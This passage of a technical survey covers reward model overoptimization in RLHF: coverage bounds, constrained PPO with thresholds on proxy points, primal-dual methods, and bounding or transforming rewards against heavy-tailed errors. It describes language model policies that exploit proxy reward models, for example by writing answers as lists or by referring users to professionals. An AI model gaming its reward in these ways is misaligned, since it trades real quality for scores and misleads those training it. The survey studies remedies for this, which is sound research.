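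The guarantees do not cover policies that move far from the reference policy. The average of a ratio is at least the exponential of its average logarithm, so C is at least e^KL, which is 485 million at 20 nats. For √(C/n) to stay small, the KL divergence must stay below roughly log n, which is 11.5 nats for 100,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues reached the same rule by a different argument.

RPO uses a less strict measure of coverage, which compares the errors that plausible reward functions make on the policy's responses with the errors they make on the dataset. If a reward model generalizes well, this measure can stay small even when the policy writes text that the reference policy would almost never produce. But nobody can compute it for a real language model, because it depends on the true reward. Choosing β for χPO is similarly difficult. The best value depends on how well the data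 cover the policy to be matched, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find that value from data. A default value that doesn't require this knowledge gives a weaker bound, proportional to C instead of √C.

### Good responses outside the data

If the unseen response in Liu's example had a true reward of 2 instead, the dataset would still be a single comparison between the other two responses, and RPO would still learn to give the response worth 1 every time. A method that happened to favor the unseen response would earn twice the reward. The data are identical in both versions of the example, and a pessimistic method accepts a lower reward in this version to avoid the loss in the original.

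How much this limits the policy depends on where the dataset's responses came from. Imitating the preferred responses may sacrifice little quality if a strong model wrote them. But if they came from a weak early version of the policy, the dataset may contain nothing similar to the best answers a trained policy could write. χPO could then raise the probability of such answers only by a limited factor, and behavior-supported regularization would block any that needed an unsupported token. New comparisons that include the policy's own responses could help it learn these answers, but would require more human labels.

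## The case for holding each reward at a threshold

The methods so far treat the proxy reward as a single number. Many developers build it from several scores, such as one for helpfulness and another for safety, so that they can retrain or replace one without changing the others. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue that each component of a composite reward is a useful guide only up to a certain value, its proxy point, beyond which raising it lowers the gold reward. Maximizing a sum with fixed weights does nothing to prevent a component from rising past its proxy point.

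Suppose two components have proxy points of 0.48 and 0.23. When the policy scores 0.48 on the first, it might score only 0.20 on the second. By the time the second reaches 0.23, the first might be at 0.51. Stopping early loses what the second component could still add, but continuing causes damage by pushing the first past its proxy point. Other weights might bring both components to their proxy points at the same time, but training would have to stop at that moment. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore give each component a target and let the weights change during training.

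### Finding the proxy points

They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation, given the few lines before it. The conversations came from DailyDialog, a collection of human dialogues with about 35,000 training utterances. One reward was METEOR, a machine-translation metric that measures how closely the model's line matches the words, synonyms and phrasing of the actual next line in the transcript. The other, intent, was 1 if a classifier put both lines in the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise. Neither reward was a model learned from human preferences, though a later study reran constrained PPO with one.

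In place of a gold model, the experimenters averaged six other text metrics. Three measure overlap with the transcript, and three measure the diversity and length of the output. They looked for a metric on which both rewards would overoptimize, and did not intend it to represent human preferences. The experiment can therefore test a remedy for proxy points, but it can't show how often real composite rewards have them. The three overlap metrics, which make up half of the evaluation score, also measure much the same thing as METEOR.

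To find the proxy points, they first ran PPO on each reward alone, without a KL penalty and with five random seeds. The evaluation score rose and then fell for both rewards, all within about 2 nats of the starting policy. But the two rewards are correlated, so training on one also changes the other, and the best value of each depends on the value of the other. They therefore pooled the ten runs, fitted a surface giving the evaluation score for every combination of intent and METEOR, and took its highest point, 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. These values differed from the proxy points found one reward at a time.

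The surface is a degree-10 polynomial fitted to 20 evaluations per run, or 200 in all. It is only a prediction, and its highest point may not be one that any run visited. The maximum stayed in the same region when the fit used 10 or 5 evaluations per run, which is encouraging. However, a full degree-10 polynomial in two variables has 66 coefficients, so the 50 points from five evaluations per run would not be enough to determine the surface on their own.

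The method also assumes that the two scores are enough to predict quality. Two policies could both score 0.48 and 0.23 even if one writes much worse text. The constrained objective addresses this by choosing the policy closest to the reference policy among those that meet the targets.

### The constrained problem

Write θ_i for the target of reward r_i. The version that worked best, ξ-PPO, aims to

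minimize KL(π, π_ref) subject to E_π[r_i] = θ_i for every i.

Without the targets, the solution would be the reference policy itself. The standard way to handle such constraints is to combine them with the objective in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, ξ) = −KL(π, π_ref) + Σ ξ_i·(E_π[r_i] − θ_i).

Each ξ_i is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on one constraint. Training changes the policy to raise L and changes the multipliers to lower it. The slope of L with respect to ξ_i is E_π[r_i] − θ_i, so a multiplier rises while its reward is below target and falls while its reward is above target. At the solution, every reward is at its target and the multipliers stop changing.

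Moskovitz and colleagues compared four ways of using the targets.

| Method | Objective | Condition on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| ξ-PPO | Minimize KL | Equal to its target |
| μ-PPO | Minimize KL | At least its target |
| All-PPO | Maximize a weighted sum of rewards, within a KL limit | At most its target |
| PPO-SAT | Minimize the weighted squared distances from the targets | None |

All-PPO's objective pushes the rewards up while its constraints push them down, and its multipliers oscillated badly in the experiments, even though it looks like the most natural way to apply the diagnosis. PPO-SAT has no multipliers, so someone still has to choose its weights.

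PPO-SAT also has a problem with the intent reward. As printed, it compares the score of each response with the target, whereas the other methods compare the average. A response's intent score is either 0 or 1, so it can never equal 0.48. A mismatch costs 0.48² = 0.23 and a match costs 0.52² = 0.27, which makes failing to match the intent slightly better. A weak result for PPO-SAT is therefore poor evidence against aiming at targets without multipliers. (A target for the average also differs from a hard ceiling on the reward of each response.)

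### How the weights move

Unbounded multipliers were unstable, so the experimenters passed them through a function that limits their size. ξ-PPO uses tanh, which keeps each weight between −1 and 1. μ-PPO uses the sigmoid σ, which keeps it between 0 and 1. With N rewards, the policy update combines the advantages, which measure how much better a response did than expected:

(N − Σ f(ξ_i))·A_KL + Σ f(ξ_i)·A_i,

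where f is the bounding function, A_i is the advantage for reward i and A_KL is the advantage for staying close to the reference policy. As the weights on the rewards grow, the weight on staying close shrinks.

For an observed average score v, the multiplier changes by s·(θ − v)·f′(ξ), where s is the step size. The table shows the intent weight over four updates, with a target of 0.48, an illustrative step size of 10 and multipliers that start at zero.

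| Intent score observed | Weight in ξ-PPO | Weight in μ-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.525 |
| 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.513 |
| 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.500 |
| 0.50 | −0.16 | 0.488 |

A score of 0.44 is below target, so both weights rise. At 0.50 both fall, and by the third such update the ξ-PPO weight is negative, so training rewards the policy for lowering its intent score. The sigmoid keeps μ-PPO's weight above zero, so μ-PPO always gives some reward for raising a score that has already passed its target. In the experiments, μ-PPO's intent score kept rising past the proxy point, and Moskovitz and colleagues suggest this as a reason μ-PPO finished slightly behind ξ-PPO.

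The table also shows that the weight responds with a delay. After the first score of 0.50, the ξ-PPO weight is still 0.23, so training keeps pushing the score up although it is already above the target. To limit this delay, the experimenters used very little momentum in the multiplier updates. They also measured the gap using the rewards actually received, because the critic's estimates were inaccurate early in training.

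If a threshold is too high to reach, the weight on that reward climbs toward 1. If this happens to every reward, the weight on the KL penalty falls toward zero, and training becomes ordinary reward maximization. This brings back the overoptimization that the thresholds are meant to prevent.

### What the constraints gained

ξ-PPO and μ-PPO had the best evaluation scores over 128,000 training steps and five seeds. In the plots, ξ-PPO reaches about 0.70, while the best of the ordinary PPO runs stays below 0.68. To make the comparison fair, the experimenters chose PPO's weights from ten trial runs, the same number as they had used to find the proxy points. The search appears to have varied only the weights on the two rewards, with PPO's KL target fixed at 0.5 nats. The gain is therefore over PPO with tuned weights, and a better KL target might have reduced it.

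Sample outputs illustrate the size of the improvement. In one conversation, a doctor has just told a patient with a sore throat and headache that an examination is needed. ξ-PPO generated "What is your condition? Do you have any fever?" and scored 0.70. Ordinary PPO generated "What's the matter? You're always so busy." and scored 0.64. Both are poor continuations, but ξ-PPO's fits the setting.

When the experimenters trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, without changing their settings, ξ-PPO was more stable on average over three seeds. This result is the most direct support for the diagnosis, since the fixed weights had been tuned for the shorter run. However, one ξ-PPO run became unstable after about twice the normal training time. Its METEOR score fell below the target, and its evaluation score dropped with it.

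The results depended on the choice of thresholds. Thresholds 10% lower (about 0.43 and 0.21) sped up early progress, because the policy soon met them and could start moving back toward the reference policy, but the evaluation score leveled off lower. Thresholds 10% higher (about 0.53 and 0.25) led the policy past the useful range and also gave a worse result. Thresholds from the joint surface worked better than those found for each reward alone. A developer would therefore need to know the proxy points to within less than 10%, at least in this setting, and could not safely reuse values found for one reward at a time.

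### Searching for thresholds during a run

Fitting the surface took ten runs before the constrained run could begin. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find the thresholds within a single run, using the Nelder-Mead algorithm, which needs no gradients. With two rewards, it works as follows:

1. Start with three pairs of thresholds near the initial policy's own scores.
2. Train with ξ-PPO until the policy meets each pair, and record the evaluation score there.
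3. Replace the worst pair with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two. If the reflected pair does well, try a point further in that direction. If it does badly, try a point closer in.
4. Repeat, and keep the best pair found.

The search gives no pair of thresholds more than an eighth of the training steps, because it could otherwise spend most of the run on targets the policy cannot meet. It took 256,000 steps and about 20 hours on one A100 GPU, whereas ten exploratory runs and a final one take about 1.4 million steps, at 8 to 10 hours per run. The search performed well, but it sometimes settled on a local maximum and could pass through a better policy without evaluating it. The range of achievable thresholds was also small, so even the starting pairs had a fair chance of being reasonable.

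A further test added BLEU, another overlap metric, as a third reward. The search again beat PPO with a third of the total training steps, even though PPO had 15 tuning runs. But BLEU is also one of the six metrics in the evaluation score, so unless the experimenters changed that score for this test, the rewards included part of the gold standard.

### The cost in gold scores

All of these procedures require repeated access to the standard that the proxy is supposed to replace. The 200 evaluations used for the surface take almost no effort when the gold standard is an average of text metrics. If people had to judge answers to 200 prompts for each evaluation, they would make 40,000 judgments, nearly as many as the 46,000 comparisons on which Coste and colleagues trained their reward models. Five evaluations per run would reduce this to 10,000, and the search within one run would probably need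 fewer still. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest occasionally pausing training to collect human or AI judgments.

Using these judgments to set thresholds, rather than to choose the best checkpoint of an ordinary run, makes sense only if there are several reward components and they peak at different times.

### One reward and several

For a single reward, the constrained problem is closely related to the usual KL penalty. Its Lagrangian is −KL + ξ·(E_π[r] − θ). For a fixed positive ξ, dividing by ξ gives

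E_π[r] − (1/ξ)·KL − θ.

The constant θ does not affect which policy is best, so this is the standard objective with β = 1/ξ. The best policy is π_ref·exp(ξ·r)/Z. As ξ grows, its average reward rises at a rate equal to the reward's variance within each prompt, averaged over prompts. Each target strictly between the reference policy's average reward and the maximum achievable average therefore corresponds to exactly one ξ, and so to one β.

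For example, suppose the reference policy matches the intent 44% of the time on every prompt. A target of 48% requires multiplying the odds of a match by 1.17, so ξ is 0.16 and β is 6.2. A target of 60% corresponds to a β of about 1.5. Someone who tried a range of KL coefficients would find the same policies. The bounded weights do not change this, since putting weight w on the reward and 1 − w on staying close to the reference policy is equivalent to setting β = (1 − w)/w.

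A threshold on one reward therefore can't improve the frontier. It selects a point on the existing frontier and keeps the policy there, which may still be useful because the gold reward should not fall if training continues. Many PPO implementations already do something similar by setting a target KL divergence and adjusting β during training. In the version Moskovitz and colleagues describe, each update raises β if the divergence is above the target and lowers β if the divergence is below it. They point out that β then behaves like a Lagrange multiplier, with the constraint on KL instead of reward.

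With two rewards, the ideal policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(ξ₁·r₁ + ξ₂·r₂). A fixed weighted sum w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ with KL coefficient β gives the same policy if w₁/β = ξ₁ and w₂/β = ξ₂. The two thresholds therefore determine both the stopping point and the relative weights. A thorough enough search over fixed weights and β could find the same policy, but it would have to include negative weights.

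To see why, suppose the two rewards are normally distributed over the reference policy's responses, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. Let the proxy points lie 0.5 above the reference average for the first reward and 0.3 above it for the second. Optimizing only the first reward until its average rises by 0.5 also raises the second's average by 0.4, past its proxy point. Bringing both averages to their proxy points requires weights of 0.72 and −0.28, at a KL divergence of 0.14 nats instead of 0.125. A developer would be unlikely to think of giving a negative weight to a reward meant to measure something good, and all ten weightings in the PPO trial runs were positive. ξ-PPO can find such weights automatically.

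Moskovitz and colleagues make a stronger claim for adaptive weights, noting that fixed weights may not produce a policy that meets the constraints, even when they equal the optimal multipliers. This can happen when several policies tie for the best weighted reward and only some of them meet the targets. In the ideal problem, a KL penalty rules out such ties by leaving a single best policy for any set of weights. The advantage of adaptive weights would then have to come from how training proceeds, or from finding good weights with fewer runs.

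### Why the multipliers oscillate

The run that broke down after twice the normal training time illustrates a general problem. Theory for this kind of training usually guarantees only that the average of the policies produced during training approaches the solution, but developers deploy the last policy. They also can't expect a large model with weights averaged over the whole run to behave like the average policy. Moskovitz and colleagues add that oscillation is worse when a threshold lies in the middle of a reward's range. A proxy point will often lie there, since by definition the reward can rise past it.

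*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) explains the oscillation with the expression x·y. One update changes x to raise the expression, and the other changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0, but with a step size of a, each pair of simultaneous updates multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + a²), so the values spiral outward. At a = 0.6, the distance grows by 17% with each pair of updates and is more than four times as large after ten pairs.

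Their remedy, called an optimistic update, replaces the current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_(t−1) to anticipate where the policy is heading. If a reward was 0.04 below its target at the last update and is now 0.01 below, the ordinary rule still raises the multiplier. The optimistic rule uses a gap of 2 × 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.02, so it starts lowering the multiplier before the policy overshoots. Li and colleagues prove that a version that corrects both the policy and the multipliers converges to the solution at the last step when each policy update is exact. With a neural network, it gets within a distance of the solution that depends on the approximation errors.

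In a two-response example where the reference policy was already the solution, ordinary updates moved away from it and kept oscillating, while optimistic updates converged. Li and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness under a safety constraint, deliberately using step sizes large enough to destabilize the ordinary method. The optimistic method finished with better helpfulness and safety scores, but those scores came from the same reward and safety models that guided the training. The result is therefore evidence of greater stability, but it doesn't show whether gold reward improved.

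Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove the multiplier altogether. Their method maximizes

average reward − λ·max(average cost − d, 0),

where cost is a score for harmfulness, d is the highest average cost allowed and λ is a fixed penalty weight. A short argument shows why a large λ works. The best policy that respects the limit pays no penalty, so the policy that maximizes this expression must do at least as well. Any penalty it pays must be covered by extra reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the extra reward is at most R, and the average cost can exceed the limit by at most R/λ. With R = 5 and λ = 100, that is 0.05. (Pandit and colleagues state this bound for rewards between −R and R, but the argument then gives 2R/λ.)

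In practice they use a moderate λ, not one calculated from the bound. Human evaluators preferred the resulting system's answers in about 60% of comparisons, both on ordinary prompts and on attempts to elicit harmful answers. The system also used a new cost model, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the fixed penalty alone. A fixed penalty avoids a multiplier that lags behind the policy, but it switches on and off abruptly at the limit, and a noisy estimate of the average cost could switch it at the wrong time.

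### Constraints on fixed preference data

Two other methods start from fixed sets of comparisons. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, adapt DPO to a constraint on cost. For a multiplier λ, the policy should be ideal for the combined reward r − λc, but no one has collected comparisons based on that combination, only separate ones for helpfulness r and cost c. The method therefore first trains a policy π_r with ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons. Since the implicit reward of π_r stands in for r, the cost can be written in terms of two policies:

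c = (β/λ)·log(π_r/π) + a constant for each prompt.

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss on the cost comparisons in which only π is unknown. The method requires training two models, whereas earlier approaches required three (a reward model, a cost model and a policy). Du and colleagues report that it outperformed SACPO, an earlier constrained version of DPO that requires knowing the right multiplier in advance. They also report that it roughly matched a variant of SACPO that has no theoretical guarantee.

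Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, avoid the oscillation by computing the ideal policy exactly for each multiplier. The average of the constrained reward never falls as its multiplier rises, so they can find the right multiplier by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. A cautious version also raises the threshold by the estimated error of the constrained reward, which applies the idea of a lower confidence bound to a constraint. When the error estimate holds, the policy's true average for that reward meets the original threshold.

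Exact computation is practical only when there are few possible responses. In the experiment, the policy chose between two existing responses to each prompt, so it could not produce unusual text that exploits the reward model. Its average learned helpfulness score rose from −0.89 to −0.65 on the training prompts, just short of the threshold. On the test prompts, the score was −0.63, which met the threshold.

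Latham and Moharrami also point out that a fixed threshold is hard to apply to a reward learned from comparisons, because the reward has no fixed zero point. Defining the threshold as an improvement over the reference policy avoids this problem. METEOR and intent scores have fixed scales, so the problem did not arise for them. Pandit and colleagues avoid it by training their cost model on "safe" and "unsafe" labels instead of comparisons. Applying proxy points to ordinary reward models would require one of these solutions or a consistent way to calibrate the scores.

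### Thresholds set by hand

These later methods share the mathematics of ξ-PPO but mostly have a different purpose. They follow Safe RLHF, a 2024 framework that maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average harmfulness score below a limit.

| Method | What it constrains | Source of the threshold | Weight on the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and colleagues | Every reward, at its target | Gold scores | Learned and bounded |
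| Pandit and colleagues | Average harmfulness, from above | Set by hand | Fixed |
| Du and colleagues | Average cost, from above | Set to 0 | Learned |
| Li and colleagues | Average safety, from below | Set by hand | Learned, with optimistic updates |
| Latham and Moharrami | Average helpfulness, from below | 70% of the estimated possible gain | Learned |

Only the first row uses thresholds learned to prevent overoptimization. In the next three, the threshold is how much harm a developer will accept, and it doesn't depend on a gold score. In their experiment, Latham and Moharrami instead maximize safety while requiring a minimum of helpfulness, and they also chose the 70% figure by hand.

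A system that maximizes helpfulness under a limit on harm sets no upper target for helpfulness, so only the KL penalty keeps the helpfulness score from passing its proxy point. The harmfulness score is also a learned proxy with errors. If the policy exceeds the limit, the multiplier rises and increases the reward for every response with a low harmfulness score, including harmful ones that the cost model wrongly scored as safe.

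## The case for bounding and centering the reward

A threshold on a policy's average reward leaves the scores of individual responses unchanged, so a few very high scores can still strongly affect training. Bounding limits each response's score, on the view that very high proxy scores are the least trustworthy and have the most influence on training.

High scores are suspect because of extremal Goodhart. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to text that was rare in the reward model's training data, which strong optimization leads the policy to produce. High scores affect the policy through the ideal policy's formula, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), so the tenth point of reward counts as much as the first.

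*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) gives an example of two responses that would beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their Bradley-Terry rewards differ by 2.3 points, the same gap as between responses that would beat it 50% and 91% of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw reward raises the odds of the slightly better response relative to the other tenfold. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 11 billion. A person would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and a learned reward model probably cannot detect it reliably.

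*GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival method, PF-PPO, which filters training responses on the premise that intermediate scores are often the least reliable. This differs from the view that the highest scores are the least reliable, but both could be right. A reward model may accurately score clearly good and clearly bad answers among ordinary responses, but be inaccurate at the extreme scores that appear only after long training.

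### Ways to limit a score

A hard ceiling replaces the reward r with min(r, c). With c = 5, responses that score 5, 8 and 50 all receive 5, so the policy gains no reward by moving from one to another.

Running standardization subtracts the mean of recent rewards and divides by their standard deviation s. It sets no limit, since a score ten standard deviations above the mean still receives a reward of 10. For the ideal policy, dividing the reward by s is the same as multiplying β by s. Rescaling between the lowest and highest scores seen so far confines the reward to between 0 and 1, but it is also linear, so if the scores span 20 points, a KL coefficient of 0.005 on the rescaled reward acts like 0.1 on the raw one. Each new extreme score widens the span, which strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Clipping to within one standard deviation of the running mean sets a ceiling, but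 the ceiling rises as the policy's scores rise.

Wang and colleagues derive a smooth transform from a statement of what training should achieve. They want the trained policy to produce what the reference policy would produce if its response were known to be good. By Bayes' rule, that policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·P(good|x, y). An exponent of 1/β on the second factor controls how strongly it counts. The ideal policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref·exp(u/β) for a reward u, so the two match if u = log P(good|x, y). If "good" means that a person would prefer the response to a reference response, the Bradley-Terry model gives this probability as σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. The reward for training is therefore

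u = log σ(r − r_ref).

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the logarithm. Its method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses σ(r − r_ref) as the reward. This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the response beats the reference. By default, PAR averages it over ten reference responses per prompt. The table compares the two transforms at different margins r − r_ref. The slope is the increase in transformed reward per extra point of raw reward, and without a transform it is always 1.

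| Margin | Log-sigmoid reward | Slope | PAR reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5.01 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| −2 | −2.13 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 5 | −0.007 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

Both transforms nearly stop rewarding further improvement once a response scores 5 points above the reference. For a response 5 points below the reference, the log-sigmoid, which has no lower bound, still gives almost the full incentive to improve, while PAR gives almost none. PAR therefore depends on the policy starting close to the reference, where its slope is steepest.

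The choice of reference determines where the reward levels off. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set r_ref at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, estimated from 64 sampled responses. Most initial responses then lie on the steep part of the curve. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. Fu and colleagues used ordinary samples from the starting model.

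PAR acts like the raw reward with a KL coefficient that rises with the score of each response. Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005. For a response that scores near the reference, where PAR's slope is 0.25, the local incentive is the same as under the raw reward with a coefficient of 0.005/0.25 = 0.02. At a margin of 5, the equivalent coefficient is about 0.75.

### What centering does by itself

Subtracting r_ref from the raw reward doesn't change the optimal policy, because r_ref is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels out. Wang and colleagues confirmed this in training, where centering alone didn't change PPO's results.

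Centering matters when the reward then goes through a nonlinear transform. Preference comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so a reward model might give an average answer to one question a score of 4. Without centering, the sigmoid maps that score to 0.98 and an answer 2 points better to 0.998, whereas centering first gives 0.50 and 0.88. The uncentered sigmoid would also be almost flat around the average score of a prompt where that average was −4. In the same experiment, the log-sigmoid without centering gave worse results than no transform.

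Subtracting the reference response's reward also gives ensemble members the common zero point that WCO and UWO need, because a member's offset on a prompt applies equally to the response being scored and the reference, so it cancels.

Finally, centering can make training less noisy. PPO's critic has to learn how scores differ from prompt to prompt, and subtracting a reference score removes some of that variation. GRPO already subtracts each group's mean reward, so it gains little from a separate baseline unless a nonlinear transform comes between the two subtractions.

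### What a bound can change

A reward between 0 and 1 limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference policy. The reference policy has no KL penalty and an average reward of at least 0. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the objective, so its average reward must be at least as large as its penalty, β·KL. Since that average cannot exceed 1, the KL divergence is at most 1/β. For PAR, the limit is half as large when the reference responses are sampled from the reference policy. That policy's average reward is then exactly 0.5, because either of two independent samples is equally likely to be the better one. The optimal policy can gain at most another 0.5 in average reward, so its KL divergence is at most 0.5/β nats.

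With β = 0.005, the limit is still 100 nats, far more than best-of-n can reach in practice, so it is too loose to explain why PAR would prevent overoptimization.

A bound also does not correct a wrong ranking. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so on every prompt the response with the highest raw score also has the highest transformed score. If r_ref is fixed for the prompt, best-of-n therefore picks the same response with or without the transform, and its gold-reward curve does not change. In reinforcement learning, the transform only weakens the preference for an overrated response. If a good answer has a margin of 3 and a bad one has a margin of 10, their PAR rewards are 0.953 and almost exactly 1. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the bad answer against the good one by 1.6, compared with e⁷⁰ for the raw reward. With β = 0.005, the factor under PAR rises to about 13,000.

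A hard ceiling is stricter because it creates ties. If ties are broken at random, best-of-n with a very large n picks a random response from those that reach the ceiling. The KL divergence then levels off at −log p, where p is the reference policy's probability of reaching the ceiling. If 1% of responses reach it, the divergence levels off at 4.6 nats. The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same limit, however small β is. The gold reward also levels off, at the average for responses that reach the ceiling, so the ceiling works like a stopping rule applied separately to each prompt. It has to be low enough to cut off untrustworthy scores, but lowering it too far gives up attainable reward.

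A transform that preserves the ranking can still improve the frontier, because it changes how far the policy moves on each prompt. Compared with the raw reward, a saturating reward moves the policy less on prompts where very high scores are available and more on prompts where the answers are still poor.

### Rare responses with enormous scores

The strongest theoretical argument for a bound concerns heavy-tailed errors, whose probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. It proves that if the error is heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

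The construction leaves the reference policy almost unchanged but raises the probability of an error above a threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average proxy reward, because each such response contributes at least t. For example, suppose the reference policy's probability of an error above t is 1/t³ and c is 10. The table shows the approximate KL divergence needed for the 10-point gain, with an exponential tail for comparison.

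| Threshold t | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL, heavy tail (1/t³) | KL, exponential tail (e^(−t)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | once in 1,000 responses | 0.02 nats | 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | once in 100,000 responses | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With the heavy tail, but not the exponential one, the policy can achieve the same gain in average proxy reward with less KL divergence by using rarer and more extreme responses. It still behaves like the reference policy at least 99.9% of the time, so if the true reward has light tails, its average hardly changes. The KL penalty has then permitted a huge proxy reward with almost no gain in quality, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

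Bounding each response's reward at 1 prevents rare responses from raising the average reward much, because a response given once in 1,000 times can then add at most 0.001. More generally, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average cannot rise by more than √(KL/2), by Pinsker's inequality. A KL divergence of 0.02 nats therefore permits a gain of at most 0.1.

The bound has to apply to each response's reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a sigmoid to the policy's average reward does not help, because a rare response with a very large score can still bring the transformed average close to its maximum with almost no increase in KL divergence. Constraints on average reward have the same weakness if individual scores are unbounded.

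A bound can also cause harm when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa's example is a stock-trading agent whose clipped reward would give it no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 has long been routine in Atari games, where changes in the score are only a proxy for playing well.

It is less clear that existing reward models have such errors. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with reward models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They then searched for token sequences with high scores. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and an average reward about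 0.02 higher. The paper prints 0.026, but the scores it lists give 0.019. A stronger search might find worse cases, and future reward models might have heavier tails.

They also prove that if error and true reward are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. Since reward models with light-tailed scores do lead to overoptimization, the researchers suspect that error is not independent of true reward and that responses with large positive errors tend to be bad. Bounding the reward is a sensible precaution against heavy tails, but this argument doesn't explain any benefit it has with current reward models.

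### Changing the penalty instead

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward unbounded and replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. For order 2, this divergence equals the logarithm of C, the coverage coefficient that χPO penalizes. The ideal policy then multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a power of its reward above some threshold, instead of by an exponential. If the order is 2 and the threshold is 0, the multiplier for a response that scores 50 is ten times the multiplier for one that scores 5. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, it would be e⁴⁵ times as large. The paper proves that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence bounds the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

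Their experiment does nearly the opposite of PAR. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps, using a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy and a stronger reward model as the gold standard. Before training, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. The eighth power turns a score of 2 into 256 and a score of 3 into 6,561, but the ranking of responses stays the same. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. Higher-order Rényi penalties gave smoother results.

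This is direct evidence that the shape of the reward matters in reinforcement learning even when the ranking doesn't change. But it does not isolate the effect of heavy tails. The experimenters kept the KL penalty's coefficient at 1 throughout, so stretching the scores may also have weakened the penalty relative to the reward. The scores were also artificial, so we can infer little from them about how often the problem occurs with an ordinary reward model.

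### The log-sigmoid in practice

Wang and colleagues tested their transform on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. They trained a small PaLM 2 policy with PPO against reward models of 220 million parameters, repeating the training with different KL coefficients. They evaluated the trained policies with a much larger reward model trained on the same preferences, and with a larger PaLM 2 model that chose between their answers and the starting policy's.

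The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every KL divergence, under both evaluators, so the transform did more than slow the policy's drift from its starting point. It needed smaller KL coefficients to reach the same divergence, because a saturated reward stops pushing the policy away from that point.

At similar KL divergences, the policies trained on transformed rewards produced fewer responses with very high proxy scores and fewer with very low ones, as expected from the diagnosis. They also relied less on two known shortcuts: writing answers as lists and telling the user to consult a professional. These results make it more likely that the higher win rates reflect better answers, although the larger reward model may share some errors with the smaller one because both were trained on the same comparisons.

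The transform also suggests how to combine several rewards, the problem that proxy points address. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the sum of the two log-sigmoid rewards is the log-probability that the response is both helpful and harmless. A very high reward for one quality then can't make up for a failure in the other, as it can when raw rewards are added. For example, a response with a 90% chance of being good in each respect has the same total raw reward as one with chances of 45% and 99%. But their chances of being good in both respects are 81% and 45%, so the transformed sum is higher for the balanced response.

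The transform therefore changes the ranking when rewards are combined. Wang and colleagues found that the transformed sum also did better than the raw sum in best-of-n with up to 191 samples, where transforming a single reward could not have changed the result. In PPO, its advantage was largest at high KL divergences, where the policy trained on raw scores got worse. Unlike Moskovitz's thresholds, the method does not require gold scores to locate proxy points. It still requires a reference level for each reward, and Wang and colleagues raised the level for helpfulness after seeing which weighting worked best for the raw sum.

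### Tests of PAR's design

Fu and colleagues base PAR on two principles: the reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. They tested both by training Gemma 2 2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback. The reward model matched about 70% of held-out preferences. DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model on 256 test prompts, judging each pair in both orders.

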